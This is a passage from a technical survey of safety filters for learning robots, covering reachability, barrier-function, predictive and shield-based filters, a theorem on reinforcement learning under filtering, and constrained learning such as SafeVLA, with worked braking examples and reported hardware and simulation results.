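Lin and colleagues got round this limit by describing a Unitree Go1 robot dog with only three variables, two for its position and one for its heading. They treated everything the model left out as a disturbance. They computed the value function for 1,000 random arrangements of obstacles, on a grid of 100 × 100 × 60 points, and trained a neural network to predict it from a laser scan of the surroundings. The real robot walked through a maze under five controllers, ten times with the filter and ten times without it for each.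 Without the filter, 19 of the 50 runs succeeded and 31 ended in a collision. With it, 47 succeeded, one ended in a collision and two ran out of time. When the researchers laid an oil-soaked tarpaulin in front of the first obstacle, successes rose from 2 without the filter to 40 with it, though 9 runs still ended in a collision.

Those collisions are possible because the proof applies to the exact value function, and a network only approximates it. Derajić reduces the risk by writing V as the measured distance minus a correction of zero or more, which is possible because V is never larger than the present margin. The network learns only the correction, which is the 0.5 m stopping distance in the braking example. Even a badly wrong network therefore cannot put a detected obstacle inside the safe set, though it can still underestimate the stopping distance. Derajić also replaced the grid with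 a search over extreme control inputs, which produced learned filters for systems with up to 13 state variables.

How well a learned filter works also depends on what the robot can sense. Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, tested reachability filters on a Unitree G1 humanoid walking to a goal with a bin in its way. The filters adjusted only three commands (forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate) and left the 29 joints to the robot's own controller. Li trained them in simulation and then on 157 recordings from the real robot. Without a filter, the robot hit the bin in all ten test layouts. A filter using only a camera reduced this to five collisions, and filters using a laser scanner reduced it to one, with or without the camera. With both sensors, the robot reached the goal eight times, and the filter changed its command on 31.5% of steps. That rate would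 probably be lower in an ordinary room, because the bin was deliberately placed in the robot's way.

### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A least-restrictive filter ignores the margin until it has gone. A control barrier function makes the robot slow down gradually, by limiting how fast the margin may shrink. If h is at least zero throughout some safe set, the filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where the rate α is a number that the designers choose. A large margin may shrink quickly and a small one only slowly. At h = 0 it may not shrink at all, so the robot never leaves the set. Among the actions that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the robot proposed.

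For the braking robot, let u be its acceleration, which is negative when braking. The margin h = d − v²/(2a) changes at the rate dh/dt = −v(1 + u/a). At 1 m/s, with a = 1 m/s² and h = 0.3 m, the condition becomes u ≤ 0.3α − 1. If α is 1 per second, the robot must already brake at 0.7 m/s² or more. If α is 5 per second, it may still accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s².

| Filter | What it requires at 0.8 m and 1 m/s | Distance at which a robot can no longer hold 1 m/s |
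|---|---|---|
| Barrier, α = 1 per second | Braking at 0.7 m/s² or more | 1.5 m |
| Barrier, α = 5 per second | Acceleration of at most 0.5 m/s² | 0.7 m |
| Least-restrictive | Nothing yet | 0.5 m |

All three rows describe the same robot with the same safe set. The lower rate makes the robot's approach gentler, but the robot has to start slowing down a metre earlier than the least-restrictive filter would require, and it would rarely reach full speed in a small kitchen.

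Designers cannot raise α without limit, because a real filter acts only at intervals. If α is 5 per second and the filter acts every 0.3 seconds, the margin could shrink by 1.5 times its own size before the next check, taking the robot out of the safe set. According to Hsu and colleagues, α times the interval must stay below 1. Choudhary gives a version for discrete time steps, h(next) ≥ (1 − α)h(now), in which α is the largest fraction of the margin the robot may use up in one step.

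Applying the condition takes little computation even for a complicated robot, because for most common models it is a linear inequality in the action, which a standard optimisation program solves quickly. Finding a valid h is harder. Designers can write one by hand for a braking robot, but there is no general method for a walking machine with dozens of joints and feet that keep making and breaking contact. When the reachability value function is smooth, it is also a valid barrier function. Designers can then combine its large safe set with a barrier's smoother corrections, but they have to compute the value function first.

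*LEAP-CBF* (2026) directly compares filters on hardware. A Unitree Go2 robot dog had 30 seconds to walk through four waypoints while a small drone kept turning towards it at random. The filters were trained on the assumption that the drone would fly straight at a constant speed. The barrier filter did best on both safety and progress towards the last waypoint, and a reachability filter came second. When the drone turned into the robot's path, the two collided under the reachability filter but not under the barrier filter.

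A barrier function can also keep a robot able to complete its task. In *Winning a Won Game*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave a Go2 a policy that simply walked towards the far side of a 25 cm gap. They used reinforcement learning to train two barrier filters for it, along with a simulated opponent that tried to push the robot over. One filter only prevented failures such as falls. The other also kept the robot in states from which it could still cross the gap, land and stay upright. In 1,000 simulated attempts with each filter, the robot avoided failure at similar rates (85.6% with the first and 86.9% with the second), but it crossed the gap in only 0.8% of attempts with the first, compared with 89.7% with the second. With the second filter, the real robot built up speed, crouched, jumped and landed safely.

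The two filters were about equally safe, so almost all the lost crossings came from leaving the goal out of the filter's design. But designers have to give the better filter the goal, so they can no longer build one filter and use it for every task.

### Simulating the fallback

A predictive filter does not need a value for every state. It checks only the path the robot is about to take. In the basic version, which Hsu and colleagues call model predictive shielding, a program does the following at each control step:

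1. Simulate the proposed action for one step.
2. From there, simulate the fallback until a fixed time limit.
3. Pass the action if the simulated robot avoids the failure set and ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still.
4. Otherwise, apply the fallback, which passed the same test one step earlier.

Suppose the filter in the braking example acts every 0.2 seconds, and the robot proposes to continue at 1 m/s. At 0.8 m from the obstacle, the simulated robot drives 0.2 m and then brakes over 0.5 m, stopping 0.1 m short, so the filter allows the action. At 0.6 m, the same action would leave only 0.4 m for braking, so the filter rejects it and brakes at once. The robot stops with 0.1 m to spare.

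The simulation's time limit must be long enough for the robot to stop. The simulated stop at 0.8 m takes 1.2 seconds. If the simulation covered only one second, the robot would still be moving at 0.2 m/s when it ended, and the filter would reject a safe action because it could not confirm the stop. The choice of fallback also affects how early the filter intervenes. A fallback that brakes at only 0.5 m/s² needs a metre to stop, so the filter would have to step in much earlier. One that can also swerve might let the robot pass close by.

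Designers need a simulator, a fallback and a set of safe end states, but no barrier function. Simulating 36 variables takes longer than simulating three, but the computation does not multiply with each added variable as it does on a grid. Disturbances add computation because the program must then track every state the robot might reach and confirm that all of them end safely. In a building the robot has never mapped, the filter can use a similar test, allowing an action only if the robot could stop afterwards within floor space it has already seen to be free. The robot therefore slows down before blind corners.

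*Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictive filter that changes where a Go2 robot puts its feet. The filter simulates the next few footsteps with a full physics model. If it predicts a collision, it simulates hundreds of alternative sequences and looks for a safe one close to the original, rather than switching to a fixed fallback. In tests, the real robot stepped between small objects on the floor, walked around a box and a set of poles, and completed every run. Each round of planning took about 0.2 seconds when the filter looked six footsteps ahead and about 0.4 seconds when it looked eight ahead.

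More computation did not always make the robot safer. When Shirwatkar and colleagues doubled the search rounds from three to six in simulation, collisions in the planned footsteps fell from 9.1 to 6.5, but the time steps in which the robot touched an obstacle rose from 28.6 to 45.8. Planning took 0.64 seconds instead of 0.26, and the robot had moved on by the time a better plan was ready. The method has no formal guarantee, because a random search can miss a safe sequence. The researchers also gave the program the position of every obstacle in advance. The method still led to fewer contacts than barrier and reachability filters that treated the robot dog as a single moving point with a heading and so could not represent where its legs were.

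### Simplex and finite-state shields

Two older ideas resemble safety filters. One is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s and which switches between two complete controllers. A capable but untrusted controller normally runs the machine. If the machine nears the limit of what a simpler, trusted controller can recover from, the trusted one takes over completely until the danger has passed. A safety filter can also switch, but it doesn't have to. For example, the barrier filter with α = 1 only makes the robot brake at 0.7 m/s², and the robot's own policy still chooses the route.

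Lin and colleagues compared their filter with Agile But Safe, which has a similar structure to Simplex, except that its recovery controller is also learned and so is not trusted in the same sense. On the oily floor, the fast controller succeeded in one of ten runs on its own, two of ten with the recovery controller, and eight of ten with the filter. Agile But Safe switched to its recovery controller too late because it could not measure how much the robot was slipping.

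Shields, in the original sense, work on a finite-state model, like the plan checkers that use temporal logic. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced them for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). A program starts with a list of states and a rule. It removes every state in which every available action might break the rule or lead to a state already removed, and repeats this until there are none left to remove. While the robot runs, the shield either offers it only actions that keep it within the remaining states or replaces a chosen action that would not. Reachability analysis uses the same backward reasoning, but shields also suit rules about order, such as "never enter the nursery before washing the wheels", which are awkward to express as a distance.

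Continuous movement is difficult to turn into a list of states. Suppose designers divide distance into steps of 0.25 m and speed into steps of 0.25 m/s. To be safe, the shield has to assume the worst case within each step. It treats a robot 0.8 m away as if it were 0.75 m away, and one moving at 1 m/s as if it were moving at 1.25 m/s. At that speed the robot would need 0.78 m to stop, so the shield would class the braking robot as doomed, although it has 0.3 m to spare. Smaller steps remove this false alarm but make the list longer, and the number of states again grows exponentially with the number of variables.

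### What pessimistic assumptions cost

Every method in this family relies on assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, and cautious designers choose pessimistic ones. Suppose the brakes in the example can slow the robot at 1 m/s², but the designers assume 0.5 m/s² to allow for a wet floor. At a distance of 0.8 m and a speed of 1 m/s, the calculated margin falls from 0.3 m to −0.2 m, so the filter treats a safe state as irrecoverable.

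The highest speed the filter permits at a distance d is √(2ad). At 0.8 m, that is 1.26 m/s with the true brakes and 0.89 m/s with the assumed ones. The pessimistic braking assumption therefore lowers the robot's permitted speed by 29%, even with a perfect filter. This has no benefit on a dry floor, but it may prevent a crash on a wet one.

Assumptions about people can limit a robot's usefulness even more. If a robot must be safe whatever the people around it do, it may have no permissible action in a crowd and stop moving. Hsu and colleagues mention prototype driverless cars that failed to find a safe moment to merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the exit ramp instead.

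Lin and colleagues measured the downside of correcting for the network's own errors. They used conformal prediction to estimate how much the network might overestimate the margin. They had to subtract 0.49 m from every prediction so that the overestimate would exceed this correction in at most 1% of cases. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would have required subtracting 0.99 m. With either correction, the filter would already control a robot with a predicted margin of 0.3 m. In simulation, a robot dog whose planner already tried to avoid obstacles succeeded in 72% of runs without a filter, 90% with an uncorrected filter and 100% with the corrected one. Its average speed in successful runs fell from 1.36 to 1.21 and then to 0.97 m/s.

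In narrow corridors, the corrected filter was too cautious to be practical. Lin and colleagues removed the correction there and had the filter ignore laser readings from outside a 90° cone in front of the robot. This made the robot useful again but removed the protection the correction had provided.

A filter does not always slow a robot down. Li's simulated humanoid averaged 0.42 m/s with the two-sensor filter and 0.40 m/s without it, while its collision rate fell from 49% to 18%. A robot can also avoid some needless caution by measuring conditions as it moves. Lin and colleagues' filter compares the robot dog's movement over the last few seconds with the simple model's predictions, and allows for larger disturbances when the two disagree. In the same simulated test, a version without this estimate succeeded in 78% of runs and averaged 0.84 m/s, so the estimate made the robot safer and faster.

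## Does overriding a robot's actions have to cost performance?

Many researchers expect a safety filter to make a robot worse at its job, for two main reasons. While the robot is learning, the filter stops it from trying some actions, so it may never discover good behaviour that is close to danger. And a policy trained without the filter keeps proposing actions that the filter rejects. For example, the filter steers the robot away from an obstacle, and the policy steers it back as soon as the way is clear. The robot then weaves back and forth without getting far, which engineers call chattering.

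Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a room with a table in it. Passing close to the table takes 20 seconds but leaves no room to stop if a child is sitting behind it. A wider, safe route takes 25 seconds. If engineers add a safety filter to a robot that has already learned the short route, the filter may brake it and turn it back so often that the crossing takes 40 seconds. A robot that took the wider route from the start would lose only five seconds instead of 20, so the time lost depends largely on whether the robot can learn that route with the filter running.

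### The theorem

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under idealised conditions, overriding a robot's actions need not reduce its performance. In this setting, a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1, and the return is the expected total of these discounted rewards. The aim is to find the policy with the highest return among those that have no chance of ever entering the failure set. Constrained reinforcement learning, by contrast, only limits the expected penalty for failures, so it can permit an occasional disaster.

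The theorem assumes a perfect filter, meaning a least-restrictive one. The filter is a function φ that maps a state x and a proposed action u to an action φ(x, u) that keeps the robot in the maximal safe set. If u would already keep the robot in that set, then φ(x, u) = u.

The proof treats the filter as part of the robot's environment, so braking is just what happens when the robot drives at the table. Every training run starts in the maximal safe set and the filter keeps the robot there, so the robot never fails while it learns. The filtered environment has fixed rules and bounded rewards, so an algorithm that converges on every problem of this kind also converges here, provided it still explores enough.

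It remains to show that the learner converges to the best safe behaviour. Let J(x) be the highest return the robot can obtain from state x in the filtered surroundings. It satisfies

J(x) = max_u { r(x, φ(x, u)) + γ E[J(x′)] },

where r is the reward, x′ is the state that follows φ(x, u), and E is the average over chance. As u runs through all possible actions, φ(x, u) runs through exactly the safe ones, because the filter never gives out an unsafe action and leaves every safe one unchanged. The maximum over all proposals is therefore the same as the maximum over safe actions, and J obeys the same equation as the best return of any safe policy. Since γ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the two returns are equal. A policy that comes within ε of the best return in the filtered surroundings also comes within ε of the best safe return, as long as the robot keeps using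 the filter.

The delivery robot's policy therefore needs no information about how the filter works. A crossing takes 40 seconds when the robot heads for the gap beside the table and 25 seconds when it takes the wide route, so the robot learns to take the wide route because the reward is higher. The theorem does not guarantee 20 seconds, because its benchmark is the best safe policy, not the best policy overall.

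The same argument shows how a conservative filter can reduce performance. If the filter rejects a safe action, the robot can never take it, so the maximum covers fewer options. Performance stays the same if the robot can do equally well without the rejected actions, but it can fall substantially if the robot needs them often.

### Two simulated car tasks

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of test tasks. In one task, the car drove to a goal inside a square wall, with four pillars in the way. In the other, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside a wall. Hitting a pillar or crossing the wall counted as a violation. They trained each method five times, with a different random seed each time.

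The car has 40 sensor readings in one task and 72 in the other, far too many for an exact filter. The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning to train a fallback and a safety value function, and built two approximate filters from them. The value filter allows an action if the learned value is high enough. The rollout filter is a predictive filter that simulates up to 100 steps of the fallback and requires the car to come almost to a stop within them.

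They compared these filters with two methods that didn't use them. One ended the training run at each violation, so the car lost all further reward. The other, constrained policy optimisation, kept the expected cost of violations near a set limit.

With the rollout filter, the car committed no violations in either task with any of the five seeds. With the value filter, it committed some, because the learned values contained errors, but fewer than with either unfiltered method. Final returns with either filter matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods.

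In the circle task, the car with the rollout filter also learned faster and ended with a higher return than all the others. Driving fast near a wall often ends in a crash, which ended the run for the unfiltered learner. The filter blocked those attempts, so the car spent more of its training on driving that could earn reward. In the goal task, the shortest path often avoided the pillars anyway, and the filter made less difference to the speed of learning. Blocking exploration did not lower the car's final return in either task.

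These results have some limits. The unfiltered cars also lost reward by crashing, so the experiment does not show how much reward a car could get if it could drive through walls. The researchers tried several thresholds for the value filter and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations.

A larger limitation is that the filter also needed training, which took 2 million steps in the simulator, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for the driving tasks. The zero violations do not include any crashes during that stage. Crashes do no damage in a simulator, but they would if a robot had to train in the real world because it had no good simulator. Once the filter is trained, engineers can reuse it for any number of tasks, provided the robot's dynamics and failure set stay the same.

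### Knowing what counts as a failure

A perfect filter keeps the robot out of the failure set that its designers specified, which may not include every real harm. If the designers leave out knocking over wineglasses, the filter allows it, and a robot that learns may learn to do it regularly if that saves time. A simple formula described the failure set for the simulated car, but in a home the set varies with the household and the task.

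Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a single filter that takes part of its failure set from a sentence such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". They tested it on simulated arms with controllers that ignored the sentence. In two tasks, the arm placed a block or wiped away dirt near three objects, and the sentence named one or two of them. In the third, the sentence specified which block to pick up next for a stack, but the controller always reached for a different, closer block. The table shows results over 50 scenes per task for the filter version that used camera images.

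| Task | Completed, no filter | Completed, with filter | Broke the rule, no filter | Broke the rule, with filter | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a block | 100% | 40% | 76% | 46% | 18% |
| Wiping (share of dirt removed) | 62% | 6% | 84% | 72% | 13% |
| Stacking three blocks | 0% | 52% | 100% | 20% | 32% |
| Stacking four blocks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 36% | 69% |

(For stacking, the rule-breaking figures include runs in which the arm never grasped a block.)

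In the placing task, the filter prevented some collisions but also prevented most placements. The arm almost stopped wiping and still hit a named object in most runs. The robot could stack three blocks only with the filter, because the controller alone always chose the wrong block. An override can therefore make a robot more successful when following the rule is part of the task.

Poor perception accounts for only about a third of the lost placements. The arm completed 60% of placements when the filter received exact object positions instead of images. The controllers also had not been trained with the filter, and these experiments cannot show how much that mattered.

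The filter did respond to the wording. In a version of the placing task, the controller drove the arm directly at an object. The arm touched the object in 74% of runs when the sentence did not name it and in 26% when it did. With objects that had not appeared in training, the figures were 60% and 52%, so the filter barely distinguished named objects from unnamed ones.

Training such a filter also requires someone to label which states are failures. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether vision-language models could do this, using 250 images that showed a violation and 250 that did not. The most accurate of the eleven models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4% of the violations and 95.2% of the harmless images. They did not test its successor, ER 2. A filter trained on labels like these would permit some of the harm it was meant to prevent, and the robot would not learn to avoid that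 harm however long it trained with the filter.

### Knowing how the robot moves

The maximal safe set also depends on how the robot moves, and designers rarely have an exact model of its motion. Some recent filters use a world model, a network that predicts the next state in a compressed form learned from camera images and other sensor data. The filter learns its safety values from simulated runs inside the world model, so prediction errors become errors in the safety values.

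In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) make the filter more cautious when its world model has recently been wrong. At each step, the filter measures the distance between the state it predicted and the state it infers from new observations. It then judges the proposed action by the least safe state within a certain radius of its next prediction. The radius grows with the recent errors, so the filter intervenes earlier when its predictions have been poor and rarely intervenes unnecessarily when they have been accurate.

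Adaptive conformal inference sets the radius. Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, it adjusts its threshold after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ).

Here missₜ is 1 if the error at step t is larger than the radius and 0 otherwise, α is the share of steps on which designers accept a miss, and λ controls how fast the method adapts. The radius is set so that a share 1 − αₜ of past errors fall within it. Cao and Bansal use α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, so each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which tends to widen the radius, and each step without a miss raises it by 0.01, which tends to narrow the radius. These changes cancel out when one step in five is a miss.

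Whatever causes the errors, the share of misses over T steps differs from α by at most (max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(λT), which here is 17/T. This bound doesn't restrict the share during the first 17 steps. After 340 steps, or about 23 seconds at 15 steps a second, the share must be within 5 percentage points of 20%.

Cao and Bansal also cap the radius, because a very large one would include states that could never occur. With the cap, the guarantee holds only if the new run resembles earlier calibration runs. It also covers only the size of the prediction errors, not how often the robot has an accident.

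In one simulated test, a car entered a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the world model's training data. Existing filters let it crash. One of them estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several predictors, but they all made nearly the same mistake, so they hardly disagreed. The new filter intervened early because the prediction error was growing, and the car avoided a crash.

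They also simulated an arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When they delayed the images or gave the world model the wrong time step, the arm succeeded most often with the new filter. However, it left more tasks unfinished than under normal conditions, because the policy had never learned to resume a task after the filter moved the arm to safety. The filter based on disagreement led to fewer failures in these conditions, but it classified so many situations as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled.

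Cao and Bansal then ran 480 trials with a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. With delayed images, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best one. But the arm was replaying recorded movements, so the trials do not show whether a policy could have finished the job after an override.

Derajić tested two filters with the same policy, and the results show how much performance depends on the filter's quality. The policy flew a simulated drone straight toward its goal and did nothing to avoid obstacles. The drone succeeded in 58.5% of 200 runs with a hand-tuned barrier filter and 91.5% with a learned filter that accounts for the drone's limited acceleration. Both filters had been set up for obstacles with a radius of 0.5 m. When the radius varied from 0.2 m to 1 m, success fell to 45.0% with the hand-tuned filter but only to 90.5% with the learned one.

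A filter can also improve performance if a robot fails mainly by crashing. Derajić tested a real ground robot that drove at a constant speed and could not stop. The robot completed two of ten courses with a planner that checked only its distance from obstacles, and all ten with the learned filter added to the same planner.

The learned filter assumes that the robot's current map shows every obstacle nearby. Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2025) explain in *ORN-CBF* that this is reasonable if new obstacles appear only at the edge of the map and the edge is far enough away for the robot to react. In simulation, the ground robot's map extended 3 m in each direction. The robot moved 5 cm between updates and needed about 2 m to turn away from a flat wall, which left almost 1 m to spare. A child stepping out from behind a cupboard could appear much closer than the map's edge, and Derajić and colleagues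 do not try to solve this problem.

### Training the policy with its filter

The theorem applies only if the filter is in place both during and after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters in two games played by simulated robot dogs. In the first, two robots raced across a small field to reach each other's line. In the second, one robot attacked a line and the other defended it. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision.

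The researchers trained one policy with a filter running and others without it. They tested each of the others alone and with the same filter added after training. The table includes two of the policies trained without the filter, one trained by ending the game at a violation and one by subtracting a penalty from the reward.

| How the policy learned | Filter in use | Race: won | Race: no violation | Attack and defence: won | Attack and defence: no violation |
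|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | Yes | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Game ended at a violation | No | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Game ended at a violation | Added later | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Penalty for violations | No | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 68.9% |
| Penalty for violations | Added later | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% | 76.6% |

A robot's win rate did not depend only on its safety, even though a violation loses the game. In the race, the policy trained with a penalty became almost as safe as the best policy once it had a filter, but it still won only 53.5% of its games. In the attack and defence game, adding a filter to the policy trained by ending games cut its win rate from 68.1% to 46.0% without making it any safer.

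Wu and colleagues found that in some situations, policies trained without the filter repeatedly proposed unsafe moves, so the filter kept overriding them. The policy trained with the filter learned tactics that avoided needless overrides. It also learned feints and abrupt turns earlier in training, which the researchers attribute to the filter steadying the robot whenever it neared danger.

The real robot then played against a person. Using the policy trained with its filter, it reached the line in 7 of 10 attacks and held the line in 7 of 10 defences. The best policy trained without a filter succeeded in 5 attacks and 6 defences. The filtered robot still committed a violation in 3 of its 20 trials. Wu and colleagues also extended the theorem to games of this kind, but only for opponents who make only safe moves, and a person might not.

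Retraining a policy to suit a filter can take a long time. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a robot hand with 16 joints, and each policy took at least 28 hours. They left these policies unchanged and trained a filter on top of each one in about four hours. The hand had to move a lightbulb, a rubber duck, a knife or a wineglass into one position after another. The filter added a correction to each movement and was rewarded for keeping the object in the hand longer and for making smaller corrections. It received no information about the goal.

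The researchers tested the real hand on 1,200 goals with the filter and the same 1,200 without it, using motion capture to track the object. The filter reduced drops from 16 to 4 and the share of goals reached from 95.2% to 91.5%. The hand therefore missed 44 more goals and avoided 12 drops, so the filter was worth using if a drop was more than about four times as bad as a missed goal. That is likely for a wineglass but less so for a rubber duck, which accounted for 29 of the 44 extra missed goals. In runs of 50 goals, the hand also reached an average of 42.9 goals before its first drop with the filter, up from 31.8 without it. This matters if someone has to pick the object up before the hand can continue.

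The filter reduced performance much less here than in the attack and defence game. One likely reason is that this filter had adapted to the policy it was correcting. Wu and colleagues' filter learned independently of the task, so only the policy could adapt, and most of the policies had no opportunity to do so.

Performance also depends on how a filter corrects actions. In simulation with the duck, Chuang and colleagues compared their filter, which made small corrections, with one that left the policy alone until it predicted a drop and then switched to a fallback. With small corrections, the hand reached 91.3% of goals and dropped the duck on 4.5%. With switching, it reached 79.3% and dropped the duck on 8.2%, hardly better than the 9.1% without any filter. The switching filter was designed to be least-restrictive, but drops were hard to predict, so it often intervened at the wrong time.

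Adapting a filter to a policy may not help with tasks far from its training. The hand picked up a duck lying on its side and stood it upright in 7 of 10 trials without the filter and 3 of 10 with it. With so few trials, the difference could be chance, but the hand also did slightly worse with the filter at flipping a wineglass and screwing in a lightbulb.

### When conditions change

The theorem assumes that the robot's dynamics, the reward and the filter all stay the same. Suppose wear reduces the maximum deceleration of the robot in the braking example from 1 m/s² to 0.8 m/s². At 1 m/s, it then needs 0.625 m to stop. A filter computed for new brakes still starts braking only when the obstacle is 0.5 m away, so the robot hits it at about 0.45 m/s.

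Assuming worn brakes from the start would prevent this but slow the robot needlessly while its brakes are good. Designers could instead have the filter adjust itself as conditions change, as Cao and Bansal's does. This reduces needless caution but makes learning harder. With a fixed filter, a given proposal in a given state always has the same average result. With an adaptive filter, the result also depends on recent prediction errors, so a move that worked a minute ago may no longer work. Designers could partly solve this by giving the policy the filter's current radius as an extra input, but the policy would then need more training to use it.

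### How long learning takes

Even if every other assumption holds, the theorem describes only the end result of learning. Oh and colleagues leave open how long learning takes. Filters can speed it up, as in the circle task, but they could also slow it down. Suppose a robot has 100 possible actions in some state, and the filter replaces 60 of them with full braking. All 60 then earn the same reward, so the learner can't tell which was closest to being acceptable.

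The convergence proofs cover fairly simple learners, such as one that stores a separate value for every state and action in a table, and generally do not extend to the large neural networks that control modern robots. The experiments suggest that such networks can still learn well with a filter, but cannot show that a particular network will reach the best safe return.

Many VLAs learn mainly by imitating people rather than from rewards, and the theorem does not apply to that kind of training. If people recorded the demonstrations without the filter, the policy has no examples of what to do after an override and may get stuck, as Cao and Bansal's arm did. Recording some demonstrations with the filter on might help by showing the policy how to continue.

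### Inherent and avoidable losses

Suppose the delivery robot's filter overestimates the robot's stopping distance, so the fastest crossing it allows takes 30 seconds. The robot's policy learned without the filter, and its crossings now take 40 seconds, which is 20 seconds longer than the original 20. Five of those extra seconds are unavoidable because the best safe route takes 25 seconds. A more accurate filter would save five, and training the policy with the filter would save the other ten.

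The inherent performance loss depends on what the designers require and what the robot can sense. Designers could reduce it by forbidding less, ignoring very unlikely disturbances, or accepting a small chance of failure. If a ceiling camera showed that nobody was behind the table, the 20-second route would be safe and the inherent loss would disappear. No filter could achieve this with only the robot's own sensors, because they cannot distinguish an empty space behind the table from one with a child in it.

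Experiments rarely separate these losses, because that requires knowing the best safe return, which researchers can calculate only for small problems. Chuang and colleagues' robot hand could probably have reached most of the goals it lost under the filter, since without the filter it reached 95.2% of its goals and dropped the object on only 1.3%. The attack and defence game gives clearer evidence. With the same filter, one policy won 46.0% of its games and another won 77.5%, so most of the first policy's poor result came from how it had learned. Engineers who judge a filter by adding it to a finished policy may therefore blame the filter for losses that further training would remove.

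## Keeping mistakes small while the robot learns

A safety filter can prevent crashes during training, but engineers have to build it first, and some harms, such as gripping a cup too hard, are difficult to specify in a filter. Other methods build caution into the learning itself. They aim for few accidents while the robot gathers experience and a policy that behaves well afterwards. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) call these aims safe exploration and safe execution in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*.

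A robot can avoid mistakes during training but make them afterwards, or the reverse. A robot that practises only with steel cups might break nothing in training, then crush the first china cup it picks up. Another might smash 50,000 virtual china cups in a simulator and then handle real china gently.

Preventing accidents during training usually requires more prior knowledge than making only the finished policy safe, because the robot can't learn where the dangers are by failing. According to *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods that only make the finished policy safe often need very little prior knowledge, while methods that also keep training safe typically assume that designers know how the robot moves or already have a safe controller.

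### A budget for accidents

In constrained reinforcement learning, the robot collects a cost as well as a reward. The cost measures harm, for example 1 for every step on which it hits something and 0 otherwise. The goal is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ b,

where J_r(π) is the expected total reward under policy π, J_c(π) is the expected total cost and b is the budget.

Designers could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each collision, but they would have to guess how large to make it. A Lagrange multiplier, λ, adjusts the penalty automatically. The training program changes the policy to increase J_r − λ(J_c − b), and after each round of practice it updates the multiplier:

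λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − b)).

The step size η controls how fast λ, the penalty for a collision, changes. The penalty rises when the robot exceeds its budget and falls when it stays under.

Suppose a robot carries trays across a kitchen. Hurrying earns a reward of 10 and causes five bumps on average, while going carefully earns 8 and causes one. The budget is two bumps per round, η is 0.1 and λ starts at 0. The robot hurries at first, so λ rises by 0.3 per round. When λ reaches 0.6, hurrying is worth 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 7 and going carefully is worth 8 − 0.6 × 1 = 7.4, so the robot switches. It is now under budget, so λ falls by 0.1 per round until it drops below 0.5 and hurrying is worth more again. From then on, the robot hurries in one round out of four and averages exactly two bumps per round.

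Real policies change more gradually than this. Even so, *ShieldVLA* (2026) reports that training with multipliers often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious. If λ is still rising and falling when training ends, the final policy may depend on when the engineers stopped.

A budget on expected cost limits only the average. In the tray example, the robot is within budget on average, but anyone in the kitchen during a hurried round gets five bumps. Similarly, a budget of 0.01 failures an hour allows an average of one failure per hundred hours. That is 20 failures for one robot in a working year of 2,000 hours, or ten every hour across a fleet of 1,000 robots.

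The budget does not distinguish between failures with the same cost. If a chipped plate and a burned hand both count as 1, all 20 failures could be burns. Designers can give serious harms a higher cost or a separate budget. They could also set the budget to zero, but then J_c − b is never negative, so λ can rise but never fall. A single accident early in training would make the robot permanently more cautious. This problem does not arise in the theorem on learning with a perfect safety filter, because the filter rules out failures without using λ.

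### SafeVLA

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied constrained reinforcement learning to a VLA that had learned by imitation. A simulated robot had to find an object in a home, pick one up, or do both. It practised in computer-generated homes drawn from a set of 150,000, with a library of 800,000 object models.

The researchers deliberately included situations in which robots tend to cause harm. The homes contained narrow corners where a robot gets stuck, obstacles it saw earlier but can no longer see, crowded fragile items, objects balanced on edges, and dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. Most violations counted as 1 for each step on which they occurred, but a violation that developed over several steps counted as 1 in total.

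The table compares the result with the original policy and with two other ways of training it further. "Cost" is the average total per run.

| Training | Find: success | Find: cost | Pick up: success | Pick up: cost | Fetch: success | Fetch: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43.0% | 13.5 | 86.0% | 10.3 | 14.0% | 14.0 |
| Reward for success only | 82.2% | 12.4 | 91.2% | 7.1 | 60.5% | 43.4 |
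| Fixed penalty for violations | 75.0% | 4.8 | 91.8% | 7.5 | 45.0% | 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5% | 1.9 | 92.8% | 0.4 | 63.7% | 8.1 |

Training for success alone made the robot much better at fetching but tripled its violations. With SafeVLA training, total cost across the three tasks was 84% lower than with success-only training, and success was slightly higher on every task. The fixed penalty reduced success on two of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues also tried other fixed penalties, but none that met the same cost limit matched the multiplier's success rate.

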